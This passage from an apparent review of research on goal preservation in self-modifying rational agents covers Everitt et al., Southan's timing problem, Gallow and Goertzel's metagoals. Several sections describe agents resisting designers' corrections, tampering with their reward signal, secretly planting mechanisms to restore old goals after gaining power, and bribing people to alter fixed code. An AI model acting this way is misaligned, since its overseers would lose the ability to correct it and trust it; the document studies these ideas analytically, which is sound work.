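| Ignorant | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Keeps |

If the hedonistic agent switches, it judges today's output by the cake goal, because that is the goal it will have at the next step. Today's paperclips then count for nothing, but tomorrow's cakes more than make up for the loss. With fewer than 20 cakes, it would have kept its paperclip goal.

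The ignorant agent cares only about paperclips, but it expects to make 10 of them tomorrow even if it switches goals. It therefore has no preference between switching and keeping its goal, and might choose by tossing a coin. If it switches, it ends up with 10 paperclips instead of the 20 it expected.

The realistic agent sees that switching its goal from paperclips to cakes would mean 10 fewer paperclips. It has to decide while it still values paperclips, so it has a reason not to switch. This is true even though it won't miss the paperclips once it values cakes, and even though some philosophers argue that an abandoned goal no longer counts.

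By the first section's test, the realistic agent values keeping its goal only as a means. Suppose a cake-making agent would still produce 10 paperclips tomorrow, perhaps to hold its recipes together. The realistic agent would then score both options at 20, and it wouldn't give up even one paperclip to keep its goal.

### What the theorems show

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt a utility function that gives every possible history a score of 1. This gives it the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In their example, a chess program rewarded for winning finds a bug in its text interface that lets it rewrite its own utility function, and it sets its utility permanently to 1. After that, it has no reason to play good chess. It may be indifferent to being switched off, or its only aim may be to survive and keep its perfect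 score, which could make it hard to stop.

The ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two plans that involve the same actions in the world, even if one of them also replaces the agent with something useless. It has no incentive to damage itself, but it might do so by accident.

The realistic agent makes only harmless changes. If its first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also be optimal by that function in every situation the agent actually reaches. If a new policy would act worse than the old one in some situation that could arise at the next step, choosing it would lower the agent's expected utility, so an agent that chooses optimally will reject it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

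Bill Hibbard had previously proved the weaker result that at least one optimal policy never changes itself. This is also true of ignorant agents, since by their own estimate they lose nothing by leaving themselves alone. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe in this sense, however the agent breaks ties.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of changing itself and evaluates the future by its current utility function. The agent needn't also value stability, and the paper's model doesn't allow it to, because the utility function can't depend on whether the agent has changed itself. The paper notes that designers could instead penalise every self-modification, but this might prevent useful changes, such as a rewrite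 that makes the agent faster with little change in its behaviour.

As the paper acknowledges, it is nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximize. The theorem about them also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change will do, which for a real agent might require a proof about its successor.

"Harmless" here means harmless by the agent's original goal, which might be bad. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct it, and may also remove features they wanted it to have. For example, they might program it to try random actions occasionally so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. If those actions lower its expected utility, it may rewrite itself to stop taking them.

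The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its evidence. The realistic chess program won't rewrite its utility function, but if its utility is the reward it receives, it might alter the chessboard program to always report a win. Omohundro discusses a similar robot that keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can increase the number without playing, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win games.

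### Agents that make mistakes

A realistic agent in this model never chooses badly, but *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers agents that fall slightly short of perfect rationality. Such an agent may choose suboptimal actions, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor.

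Suboptimal choices are the most dangerous. Suppose that an agent's choices can fall short of the best available by up to ε = 0.01, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. The most value it can get from any step onward is 10. The agent might accept a change to itself that will make it lose all 10 units 66 steps later, because the discounted loss is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0095, which is within its margin of error. But after those 66 steps, the agent will be doing as badly as possible by its original goal.

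The expected loss n steps later can be as large as ε/γⁿ, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ). In this example, the limit on the loss rises from 0.01 at the start to about 0.1 after 22 steps and about 1 after 44. An agent that cares more about the future deteriorates more slowly. If γ is 0.99, the limit takes 917 steps to reach its maximum of 100.

These figures describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will do this badly. Someone who really cares so little about the distant future can say that the agent has lost less than a hundredth of a unit. But designers may use discounting only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, in which case they would care a great deal about what happens at step 66.

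Misinformed agents do better. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit doesn't grow over time. If its beliefs about what it will observe next are wrong by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. An agent that discounts the future too steeply loses no more when it can rewrite itself than when it can't. All three agents refuse any change that looks worse by their own standards, and those standards are nearly right, so an agent with a slightly wrong goal keeps the error but doesn't make it worse.

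So an agent can have a good instrumental reason to keep its goal and still lose the goal by choosing carelessly. Knowing that it makes mistakes might help the agent, but Tětek and colleagues note that in their model, its reasoning about those mistakes could be just as mistaken.

Giving the agent a terminal value on keeping its goals would help in some cases. If it counted each change of goal as a loss of 1 unit, the loss from a change today would exceed its 0.01 margin of error. But it would also discount the penalty for a change it planned to make later. With the same γ of 0.9, a penalty of 1 unit 44 steps from now counts for slightly less than 0.01 today, which is within the margin.

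### When the same reasoning favours a change

The realistic agent in the paperclip example refuses to switch because it would lose 10 paperclips. If a baker offered it 11 paperclips to switch, it should accept, because it would get 21 instead of 20. *The Basic AI Drives* allows for exceptional systems that will want to modify their utility functions, and several later papers describe cases in which an ordinary agent would too.

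Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a system so poor that it accepts payment to adopt a goal of promoting a marketer's products. A system that has lost a war might also accept a change that keeps some of its original goals, because its enemies would otherwise destroy it.

Häggström's version is more extreme. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip machine, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the machine refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine obeys, its captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

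The same calculation usually leads the machine to keep its goal. An agent that also valued its goal's survival for its own sake might refuse, but only if it valued this more than about 10¹⁷ paperclips. Even then, it isn't clear what refusing would achieve, since a dismantled machine has no goals.

The machine has to trust its captor before it switches, because afterwards it won't care whether the heap exists. Häggström says the machine should give in under the two classical approaches, causal and evidential decision theory, but apparently not under functional decision theory. An agent following this newer theory considers what would happen if its way of deciding, and anyone's prediction of it, led to a given choice. One motivation for the theory is to make agents immune to blackmail, since a captor who could see that the machine would refuse might not threaten it.

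An agent can also have reason to change its goals when no one is threatening it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a game between Alice and an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alice can be nice or mean, and the AGI promises to reward her if she is nice. But once she has been nice, the AGI no longer has any reason to reward her. Alice foresees this, so she is mean.

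Suppose that the AGI gets 20 paperclips if Alice is nice and 8 if she is mean, and that keeping its promise to reward her for being nice would use up 5. Once she has been nice, it would have 20 if it broke the promise and 15 if it kept it, so it would break it. Alice expects this and is mean, so the AGI gets 8. Now suppose that it rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad for it as losing 10 paperclips, and lets Alice see the change. Breaking the promise would then be worth 20 − 10 = 10 to it, and keeping it would be worth 15. Alice therefore believes the promise and is nice, and the AGI rewards her. It ends up with 15 paperclips instead of 8, so the change serves its old goal.

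According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually change its goals only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its utility function. If other agents couldn't see the change, the agent would gain nothing by making it.

A reputation for honesty could serve the same purpose without any rewriting, but Miller and colleagues think that an AGI's ability to rewrite itself makes its reputation less valuable. An AGI that cheats Alice today can win back trust tomorrow by visibly changing its goals, so it has less to lose by cheating her. Other agents will realise this and trust its reputation less.

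An AGI would serve its original goal even better if it changed goals only temporarily. It could secretly install a mechanism that restored its original utility function after it had gained enough power. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AGI that has come to care about people in order to win their trust worries that its former self may have hidden such a mechanism, and spends a lot of computing power searching for it. It now has an instrumental reason to stop its old goals from replacing its new ones.

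How much an agent changes its goals depends on how powerful it is relative to others. An AGI that is far more powerful than everyone else has no need to impress anyone and can keep its original goal. One that faces a few strong rivals will probably make some changes. In very fierce competition, Miller and colleagues expect AGIs to give up nearly all of their original goals and converge on almost the same utility function, one suited to influencing each other. An AGI that kept its original goal might not survive to pursue it.

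This last prediction is speculative, but it puts an important limit on Omohundro's argument. Each change serves the goals the agent has at the time, yet after many changes, little of the original goal may remain. Even the original agent may have preferred this outcome to being destroyed.

An agent could also change its goals for reasons that don't involve other agents. Storing a complicated utility function takes resources, so Bostrom expects an agent to delete a part of it if that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever matter. For example, an agent might want one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it proves the conjecture, it could delete the half it no longer needs. Until then, as Miller and colleagues point out, it could pursue either outcome without changing its utility function.

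Finally, an agent may have a goal about its own goals. Omohundro gives the artificial example of a system whose utility is the length of time its stored utility function equals zero. In Bostrom's more ordinary examples, someone might want to become more compassionate, or might decide to have a child while expecting to love it in a way they can't yet imagine. He adds that some people may want to make their final goals more consistent.

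### What happens after a deletion

An accident or a programmer's edit could remove an agent's reason to keep its goals. Whether the agent regains that reason depends partly on whether keeping its goals was a terminal value or a subgoal.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky claims that "any subgoal that cannot be self-produced is unstable." His example is an AI that wants to improve its own intelligence. A programmer gives it a fast sorting algorithm that it would eventually have invented itself. If someone replaces this algorithm with a slower one, the AI will switch back once it notices. If someone also deletes its memory of the faster algorithm, it will look for the fastest one it can find. If someone deletes the sorting function completely, the AI will write a new one, unless the deletion has crippled it.

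A subgoal that the AI wouldn't have produced itself has no such protection. If a programmer adds one that depends on a false belief, the AI will drop it when it discovers the belief is false. Yudkowsky allows programmers to add subgoals the AI isn't yet clever enough to work out, as long as it would eventually arrive at them. He warns them not to add a subgoal just because they can think of a plausible way it serves the AI's supergoals, since people can do that for almost anything.

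Goal preservation usually passes this test. If someone deleted the paperclip machine's habit of protecting its goal, the machine could restore it by repeating the argument about paperclips and ecosystems, using only its terminal value and a reasonable idea of what would happen if it changed. A programmer who told it never to change its goal under any circumstances would have less success, because the machine wouldn't have produced that rule itself and would see no point in it if offered 10¹⁷ paperclips to change its goal.

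A second machine might value both paperclips and keeping its goals, each for its own sake. If someone deleted the second value, the machine would have no reason to restore it as an end. It would still want paperclips, so it would protect that goal as a means, like the first machine. In most situations an observer wouldn't notice any difference, but the second machine would now accept an offer that it might once have refused.

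Deleting the paperclip goal does more damage, because the first machine would have nothing left that could give it a reason to want paperclips again. Yudkowsky recognises that supergoals need protection too. An AI that treated its supergoals as only its programmers' opinion, like the craving for ice cream, could correct mistakes in them only if it still had a deeper goal of getting them right.

So goal preservation withstands deletion better as a subgoal than as a terminal value, but as a subgoal it is vulnerable to misinformation. If someone convinces the first machine that a cake-making successor would produce more paperclips, it will adopt the cake goal. When it later discovers the truth, it won't switch back, because it no longer wants paperclips. It will also have an instrumental reason to keep the cake goal, so it will resist anyone who tries to restore the old one.

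## Whether abandoning a goal can be instrumentally irrational

The paperclip machine has a reason to keep its goal, because switching would mean fewer paperclips. But having a reason to do something often doesn't make it irrational not to do it. A tall student, for example, has a reason to try basketball but can still sensibly stick to chess.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can likewise abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational. They are criticising one part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal, so we can expect a superintelligent AI to pursue them even if we don't know what it ultimately wants. Bostrom and Omohundro both count keeping one's goals as one of these instrumental goals.

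### Ronya and the cake

Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night, she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday, a friend offers her cake, and she declines.

If Ronya has been instrumentally irrational, there should be some time at which she was. The argument that there isn't one runs roughly as follows:

1. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. It requires nothing for the sake of goals the agent doesn't have.
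2. On Monday Ronya has the goal, but nobody offers her cake, so she doesn't fail to achieve it.
3. On Tuesday she turns down cake, but eating it is no longer a goal of hers.
4. So at no time does she neglect a required means to a goal she has at that time.

Southan agrees that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it is usually instrumentally rational. He claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid dropping it. He doesn't predict that intelligent machines will drop their goals, and his argument is about agents that change their goals on purpose, not those that lose them by accident.

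This is still a problem for the convergence thesis. If a perfectly rational agent may either keep or drop its goal, we can't infer from a machine's rationality alone that it will keep its goal.

### Reasons for having a goal

Ronya may have made a different kind of mistake. If cake is one of the real pleasures of her life, she had a good reason to keep wanting it. Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons, and Ronya's mistake would be a failure of ends-rationality.

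Some theories of reasons allow for such a failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a value-based theory, on which the ultimate ends a person has reason to achieve depend on what is valuable independently of her desires. On that theory, Ronya could be wrong to give up an end if it is worthwhile, and the paperclip machine could be wrong to keep its end because making paperclips is worthless.

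Supporters of the convergence thesis can't easily use this idea. They usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent that chose its ends for good reasons might conclude that paperclips weren't worth pursuing, so ends-rationality gives it another way to lose its goal. Southan and his co-authors therefore assume that the superintelligence isn't ends-rational, and ask whether means-rationality alone would make it keep its goal.

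Southan sets aside two other explanations for the same reason. An agent that believes killing is wrong may have a reason not to turn itself into a killer, but the convergence thesis is supposed to hold whether or not there are moral truths. Programmers might also give a machine a goal it could never revise, but then the machine's rationality would not explain why it kept the goal.

### Counting tomorrow's failures

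When Southan presented the paper online, several readers replied that he had left out the time that matters most, which is Monday, when Ronya makes her choice. She still has the goal then, and it concerns what she will do on Tuesday. One reader restated the goal as minimising the number of times that someone offers her cake and she doesn't eat it. That number will be 0 if she keeps the goal and 1 if she abandons it. She can work this out on Monday, so she should keep the goal.

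*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* applies the paperclip machine's reasoning to any machine that aims only to maximize its utility function and can predict which actions would alter that function.

The critics suspected that Southan and his co-authors had in mind only very short-sighted agents. If two actions each make 10 paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes, an agent that looks only at the result of its next action scores both at 10 and may choose either. Like the realistic agent that Everitt and his co-authors describe, an agent that counts all the paperclips it will ever make keeps its goal.

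The agent would have to be extremely short-sighted for the change not to matter. If it looked even two actions ahead, it would usually see that its new goal would lead it to choose a worse second action. One critic added that an agent with so little foresight probably wouldn't be capable enough to rewrite itself.

The same critic accepted that an agent with foresight could sometimes change its goal without undermining the original one. Suppose a machine wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and plans to get materials and then make the paperclips. While getting materials, it could drop the condition against killing if killing wouldn't help it make more paperclips in the next step. In a real factory, it would also have to be sure that killing would never help later on.

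Southan replied that his argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness. Ronya can look ahead to Tuesday and judge it by her present goal. But if she abandons the goal, she can also foresee that she will no longer have it. Turning down the cake would then be a failure by the standard of her former goal, but she wouldn't be failing at any goal she still has. By this count, she has no failures whichever option she chooses.

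Whether this works depends on what exactly Ronya wants on Monday. There are at least three possibilities:

| What Ronya counts on Monday | If she keeps the goal | If she abandons it | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes she turns down (fewer is better) | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| Cakes she turns down while she has the goal (fewer is better) | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Cakes she eats while she has the goal (more is better) | 1 | 0 | Keep |

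Southan's answer fits the second row, where Ronya's goal is like a club rule that binds only members, and she can avoid breaking it by leaving the club. In the third row, the goal also stops counting once she abandons it, but she misses out on a cake she would have been glad to eat. Southan says that giving up a goal needn't leave anything dissatisfied. That is true here, but Ronya would be better off by Monday's standard if she kept the goal. Southan also admits that cake isn't the best case for his argument.

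The paperclip machine belongs in or near the first row. Its goal concerns the number of paperclips, and a paperclip not made on Tuesday is missing from the total even if the machine's goal has changed by then.

### Marian and the blue wall

Another of the paper's examples, as simplified by one critic, is a better test. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She will lose the goal overnight and never finish unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She knows this but doesn't press the button.

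According to the timing argument, Marian is never instrumentally irrational. On the first day she wants a blue wall and paints as much as she can. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall.

The critic replied that she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she presses. Her mistake looks much like failing to buy enough paint for both days. She wouldn't run out until the second day, but she would have made the mistake in the shop on the first.

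Southan and his co-authors call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally means-irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will later lack the means it needs, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian runs out of paint, on the second day she will want a blue wall and be unable to finish it, whereas if she loses the goal, she will never both have the goal and have failed to achieve it.

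The critic answered that Marian is means-irrational because she doesn't take a step that she knows is necessary for something she wants. Failing to achieve a goal isn't what makes someone means-irrational. People can fail through bad luck without being irrational, and they sometimes succeed by luck after ignoring the obvious means.

The critic seems to be right about Marian. On the first day she intends the wall to be blue, believes it will be blue only if she presses the button that day, and doesn't intend to press it. Broome's requirement forbids having these three attitudes at once. If an earthquake had destroyed the wall that night, so that she never had the chance to leave it unfinished, she would still have been irrational that afternoon.

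But Marian could avoid the combination by giving up the goal immediately. Way defends the wide-scope version of the requirement in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*. An agent can comply with this version by giving up the end. If Marian stops wanting a blue wall at the moment she decides about the button, she complies without pressing the button. Ronya may also comply on Monday night, if her goal disappears as soon as she decides to abandon it. So the timing argument is strongest when an agent drops its goal immediately and weakest when the agent arranges to lose it later.

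Everyday examples give some support for this. Someone who buys an accordion, practises for a week and then loses interest in playing doesn't seem irrational, even if they have learned nothing new about accordions. They would seem irrational if they threw the accordion away while still badly wanting to play.

Expected utility theory sets a stricter standard. It requires an agent to choose the option that best serves its present goals, and dropping one of those goals is itself an option. Suppose Marian assigns a utility of 10 to a blue wall and a disutility of 2 to the effort of pressing the button and finishing the work. Keeping the goal is worth 8 to her and dropping it is worth 0, so she should keep it. This holds whether she would lose the goal overnight or at once, because she has to evaluate the change before she makes it.

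Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much instrumental rationality requires. Southan and his co-authors are right that an agent may drop a goal at will if rationality requires only that the agent avoid certain combinations of attitudes. But if an agent must do what best achieves its present goals, they are wrong about any agent whose goals extend into the future. Omohundro's argument for goal preservation uses this stricter standard, since he expects advanced systems to maximize expected utility. The timing problem only slightly weakens his argument, though it counts against the broader claim that every rational agent must keep its goals.

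### Which goals can an agent drop freely?

People think they could lose some of their desires without regret. A commenter on the online essay *To what degree do we have goals* imagines buttons that remove desires. Someone who wants peace on earth wouldn't press a button to stop wanting it, because that wouldn't make the world more peaceful. But a person who wants heroin might gladly press one to remove that desire and consider the problem solved.

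The timing argument works well for heroin but badly for peace. An addict may want the drug mainly because the craving is unpleasant, so removing the craving gives them much of what they wanted. But someone who wants peace doesn't want it on the condition that they keep wanting it. If a war broke out after they pressed the button, it would be just as bad by the standard they used when they pressed it.

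A critic used Gandhi to make the same point, since he would presumably have resisted any change that made him willing to murder. The critic thought the machines to worry about are those that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Southan answered that a terminal goal is any goal an agent pursues for its own sake, and some such goals may be shallower than Gandhi's. We don't know what a superintelligence will be like, so we shouldn't assume that it will care about things as people do.

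Southan also doubts that caring deeply about a goal settles whether an agent ought to protect it. He imagines Ally, an altruist who treats everyone's interests exactly like her own, Egon, who pursues only his own interests, and an AI whose terminal goal is to destroy buildings. Ally and Egon may relate to their goals differently than the AI does. But if someone claimed that Ally and Egon ought to protect their goals, Southan would want an explanation, and he doubts he would agree with it.

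Another critic objected that a goal the agent doesn't mind losing is hardly a goal. An employee who told her boss that her goal was to finish a report, but had no desire to finish it, would be close to lying. If having a goal means tending to choose whatever will bring it about, the same tendency should stop an agent from choosing to abandon it. Southan agreed that he needed to say more about this and said he was working on another paper about it. He also said "timing problem" was no longer the best name for his argument, because he had come to think timing wasn't the real issue.

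It is hard to describe an agent that pursues a goal seriously but doesn't care whether it keeps it. The critic who brought up Gandhi considered an agent that judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have then. That agent isn't indifferent to changing its goals, though, because it would want to give itself very easy ones, as Everitt and his co-authors' hedonistic agent does. The critic believed that people had tried to specify a truly indifferent agent but had not yet found a satisfying way to do it. A goal like the one in the table's second row comes close, but an agent with that goal could also easily avoid any difficult task.

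By the end of their exchange, Southan and this critic agreed on much. The critic suggested that AI systems may well protect their goals because people are likely to build systems that judge the future by the values those systems currently have. People are roughly like this, current systems seem to be somewhat like it, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it is a prediction about the machines people are likely to build, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro wanted an argument that would apply even to a mind completely unlike any we know.

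### Time-slice rationality

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends time-slice rationality, which seems at first to support the timing argument. On this view, what rationality requires of a person at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time. Her past and future attitudes have no special authority over her, and she should treat them much as she treats other people's attitudes.

On this view, Ronya isn't irrational on Tuesday just because she disagrees with her Monday self. The same goes for Nora, who switched from Leeds to London and back without learning anything new. If her plans on each day were consistent, and sensible given what she believed and wanted that day, she broke no requirement that Hedden accepts.

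However, his view leaves Marian open to criticism. Suppose she thinks of her second-day self as a decorator she has hired to finish the wall. If she dismisses the decorator while she still wants the wall blue, and nobody else will paint it, she makes a mistake that day. She couldn't defend herself by saying that the decorator no longer cares about the wall. By the same reasoning, she shouldn't let her future self lose interest in it.

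So the timing argument requires both that rationality makes no demands across times and that an agent may disregard a future failure because its future self won't mind. The second claim is harder to believe if we treat the future self as another person, because people who rely on someone else to do something usually still want it done after that person stops wanting it.

### Agents with random desires

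In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine the convergence thesis for agents whose intrinsic desires are randomly selected. He asks how often such agents would have reason to keep their desires, rather than whether rationality forbids changing them. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on what an AI system loses when humans override it, he finds no guarantees, only biases toward certain choices, including preserving one's desires and leaving more choices open later.

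A calculation much simpler than Gallow's analysis shows how random desires can produce a bias toward keeping them. Suppose an agent called Sia will choose between two outcomes tomorrow, and her present desires give each a random value between 0 and 1. If she keeps her desires, she will choose the outcome she now prefers, which is worth 2/3 on average. If her desires change at random, she is equally likely to choose either outcome, so the one she chooses is worth 1/2 on average by her present desires.

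So far Sia can only lose by changing her desires. But suppose keeping them and changing them also have side effects today, each with its own random value between 0 and 1. Keeping her desires is the better choice about 65 per cent of the time. In the other 35 per cent, changing them has a side effect so much better that it makes up for a worse choice tomorrow. If she will choose from ten outcomes, keeping her desires is better about 82 per cent of the time, because she has more to gain from choosing well.

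A critic complained that Gallow's simplest cases have nothing to do with instrumental convergence, which is about agents putting themselves in a better position to pursue their goals later. Gallow replied that he began with easy cases to explain the main ideas, then extended the results to sequences of choices. He also said he meant to prove things about every decision an agent might face, not one particular example.

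In this kind of decision theory, the agent judges the future by her present desires. The theory doesn't answer Southan's question of whether she has to judge it that way, but it does show what follows if she does. In about two-thirds of cases in the two-outcome example, it would be irrational for Sia to change her desires, and in the rest it would be irrational to keep them. Rationality by itself requires neither, because the rational choice depends on what else comes with the change.

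*The Veto Variable* makes a stronger claim about being shut down. If an agent's goal requires it to keep running for a certain time, stopping it early necessarily makes it achieve less of that goal, so it would count this as a loss even without any bias. Most goals don't require their own preservation in this way. The machine that wants paperclips can lose its goal without reducing the number of paperclips if another machine makes them instead. But a goal of keeping one's present goals does require its own preservation, and a goal of having consistent values comes close.

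### An agent that wants consistent values

One of Southan's critics suggested that an AI's goals would be more like people's deepest values, such as the wish to have consistent values, than like their everyday aims. He thought of these deepest values as fundamental and unchangeable.

Southan replied that people can give up even this value. Someone might value consistency for its own sake, later decide that it doesn't matter in itself, and stop valuing it. This would be a case of ends-rationality, since the person has judged the goal not worth having.

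An agent could also give up a goal without any such reason. Southan imagines the last human on earth abandoning the goal of having consistent values and then adopting inconsistent ones. He argues that this person would not be instrumentally irrational, and neither would an AI that did the same.

He allows that the last human may have made a different kind of mistake. If consistent values made this person's life go better, then their well-being has fallen and they have acted against their own interests. An AI could make this mistake only if it had well-being, and even then it might have as much reason to drop its goals as to keep them, for instance if trying to be consistent made it miserable.

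The timing argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep an agent's goals stable by making it value consistency for its own sake. Suppose an agent wants both paperclips and to keep its present goals, each for its own sake. If it stopped wanting paperclips while still wanting to keep its goals, it would be acting against a goal it still had, so even Southan could call it irrational. But it could first give up wanting to keep its goals and then give up wanting paperclips, just as the last human abandons the goal of consistency before abandoning consistency itself. If the timing argument is sound, neither step is instrumentally irrational.

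A second terminal value could give the agent a reason to keep the first, but the agent could drop the second value before the first. The agent's well-being would not necessarily give it a reason either. An agent that is rational only about means will care about its well-being only if well-being is one of its goals or serves one of them, and on Southan's view, it could drop those goals too.

If Southan's critics are right, the agent would refuse to take even the first step, which is to stop wanting to keep its goals. It would foresee that it might then lose them, which would be bad by its present standard. But an agent that judges the future by its present standard already has a reason to protect its goal of making paperclips, whether or not it values consistency.

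## Making goal preservation part of the top-level goal

An agent that judges the future by its present goal can protect that goal only if it can tell which changes threaten it. Suppose the paperclip machine rewrites its vision software to run faster, and the new version counts some staples as paperclips. The machine did not choose to change its goal, but after a few hundred rewrites like this it may be making large numbers of objects that its first version would have rejected.

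In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2008) considers how an agent might avoid what he calls goal drift by having a goal that refers to itself, such as "achieve A and keep this goal". Preserving the goal is then part of the agent's top-level goal. Goertzel treats each rewrite as a function that turns one goal into another, and asks what happens when an agent applies such functions repeatedly. He suggests that some goals would survive this better than others, and that goals people care about might plausibly be among them. But he warns that he has proved nothing and uses mathematics only to state speculative ideas clearly.

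### A goal that creates the next goal

In 2020 Goertzel described a supergoal of this kind in more detail. Let A be an ordinary aim, such as a world in which all sentient beings have plenty of growth, joy and choice. The supergoal G has three parts:

1. Achieve A.
2. Create a new goal, G₁, that is richer than G and fulfils the spirit of G.
3. Fulfil G₁.

G₁ is richer than G if it combines G with something of nonzero complexity, such as a lesson the agent has learned. The definition of G also has to specify what counts as the spirit of G.

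Part of the spirit of G is that the agent should keep creating faithful successors to its goal. G₁ is therefore to achieve A, create a richer goal G₂ in the spirit of G₁, and fulfil G₂. G₂ is to achieve A, create G₃, and fulfil G₃. With G₁ and G₂ written out, G becomes "achieve A, and create and fulfil a goal to achieve A and to create and fulfil a goal to achieve A and to create and fulfil G₃". The instruction to preserve the goal remains at every level. By contrast, an agent told only to achieve A and pass A on would create a successor with no instruction about what to pass on.

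The limit of this series is a goal G∞ that creates itself. Infinite things can behave in this way, although it looks impossible because G∞ would have to be richer than itself. For example, adding a 1 to the front of the endless list 1, 1, 1, … gives the same list. Standard set theory doesn't allow a set to contain itself, so Goertzel uses a variant that does.

Real agents only reach the finite goals in the series, so the limit matters to them only if those goals get closer and closer to it. Goertzel sketches a way to measure the distance between two goals and finds it plausible that the goals in the series do approach the limit. He compares the series to the stages of the Koch snowflake, a shape made by adding ever smaller triangles to the sides of a triangle. Each stage adds 4/9 as much area as the one before did, so the early stages look quite different from one another, but the hundredth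 and the hundred-and-first look the same.

Even if Goertzel is right, the agent's final goal may be far from its original one. Suppose the first revision moves the goal by 8 units on some scale, and each later revision moves it half as far as the one before, in the same direction. The goal will settle 8 + 4 + 2 + … = 16 units from the original. Goertzel thinks an agent's goals might stop changing much in spirit after a very large number of revisions, but he knows of no reason why an agent that starts with roughly human goals wouldn't change them radically before then.

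Much also depends on how "spirit" is interpreted. Suppose A is to make people healthy. G₁ might include mental health, G₂ might include freedom from worry, and a later goal might favour drugging everyone to keep them calm. Each goal could look like a fair reading of the one before.

### Making each change smaller than the last

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, replaces the appeal to spirit with a rule about distance. A metagoal is a goal about how to manage one's other goals. In the simplest version, the agent may change its other goals but not the metagoal or the measure of distance. The metagoal is to satisfy

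d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

where G(t) is the agent's set of goals at time t, N is the interval between comparisons, d is the distance between two sets of goals, and c is less than 1. In words, each change must be smaller than the last by a fixed factor.

If the first change has size 8, the goals can move at most 8/(1 − c) units from where they started. That is 16 units if c is 0.5, 80 if c is 0.9 and 800 if c is 0.99. The rule therefore limits drift, but the limit may be too loose to be useful.

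In practice, the agent's surroundings and its own complicated thinking will keep disturbing its goals, so Goertzel expects the changes to settle at a small size rather than vanish. Suppose each change is half the size of the last, plus a disturbance of 1 unit. The changes will then settle at 2 units, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2. A hundred changes of this size would typically move the goals about 20 units from where they began if the directions were random, and 200 units if the directions were all the same. To prevent this drift, the agent would have to compare its goals with the original ones as well as with the most recent.

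More flexible versions let the metagoal and the measure of distance change too, as long as they change gradually. But an agent that may revise what counts as a small change could eventually count a large one as small, which gives its goals a new way to drift. Goertzel also describes metagoals that let goals evolve at a moderate pace, and hybrids that allow this when conditions are good but keep goals stable when too much is uncertain. He only sketches the proofs and doesn't think anyone will fully solve the problem in a general and realistic way.

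A simpler approach would be to make part of the agent's code impossible to change. Goertzel expects an advanced system to work around the fixed part using the parts it can change, much like Omohundro's machine that felt revulsion at editing its own code. It might also bribe or persuade someone else to make the change. He would rather build the metagoal into the system's motives and its understanding of itself. His earlier paper *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) describes an architecture that designers could wrap around many kinds of AI system, and argues informally that the resulting system may keep its initial goals while becoming much more intelligent.

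### Would a subgoal do the same job?

A reader who commented on Goertzel's 2008 essay doubted that goal preservation should be a top-level goal. The reader argued that if designers can foresee situations in which abandoning the goal will look deceptively good, the AI can foresee them too and be more careful in them. If an extra top-level goal turns out to be the best protection, the AI can add one itself. The reader made an exception for an AI that is badly biased or will always be less intelligent than a human, but thought the designers of such an AI would "have much bigger problems".

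The reader also pointed out that an AI whose only goal is to be helpful will choose whichever option it expects to be most helpful. Adding a competing goal either doesn't change that choice or makes the AI choose something less helpful.

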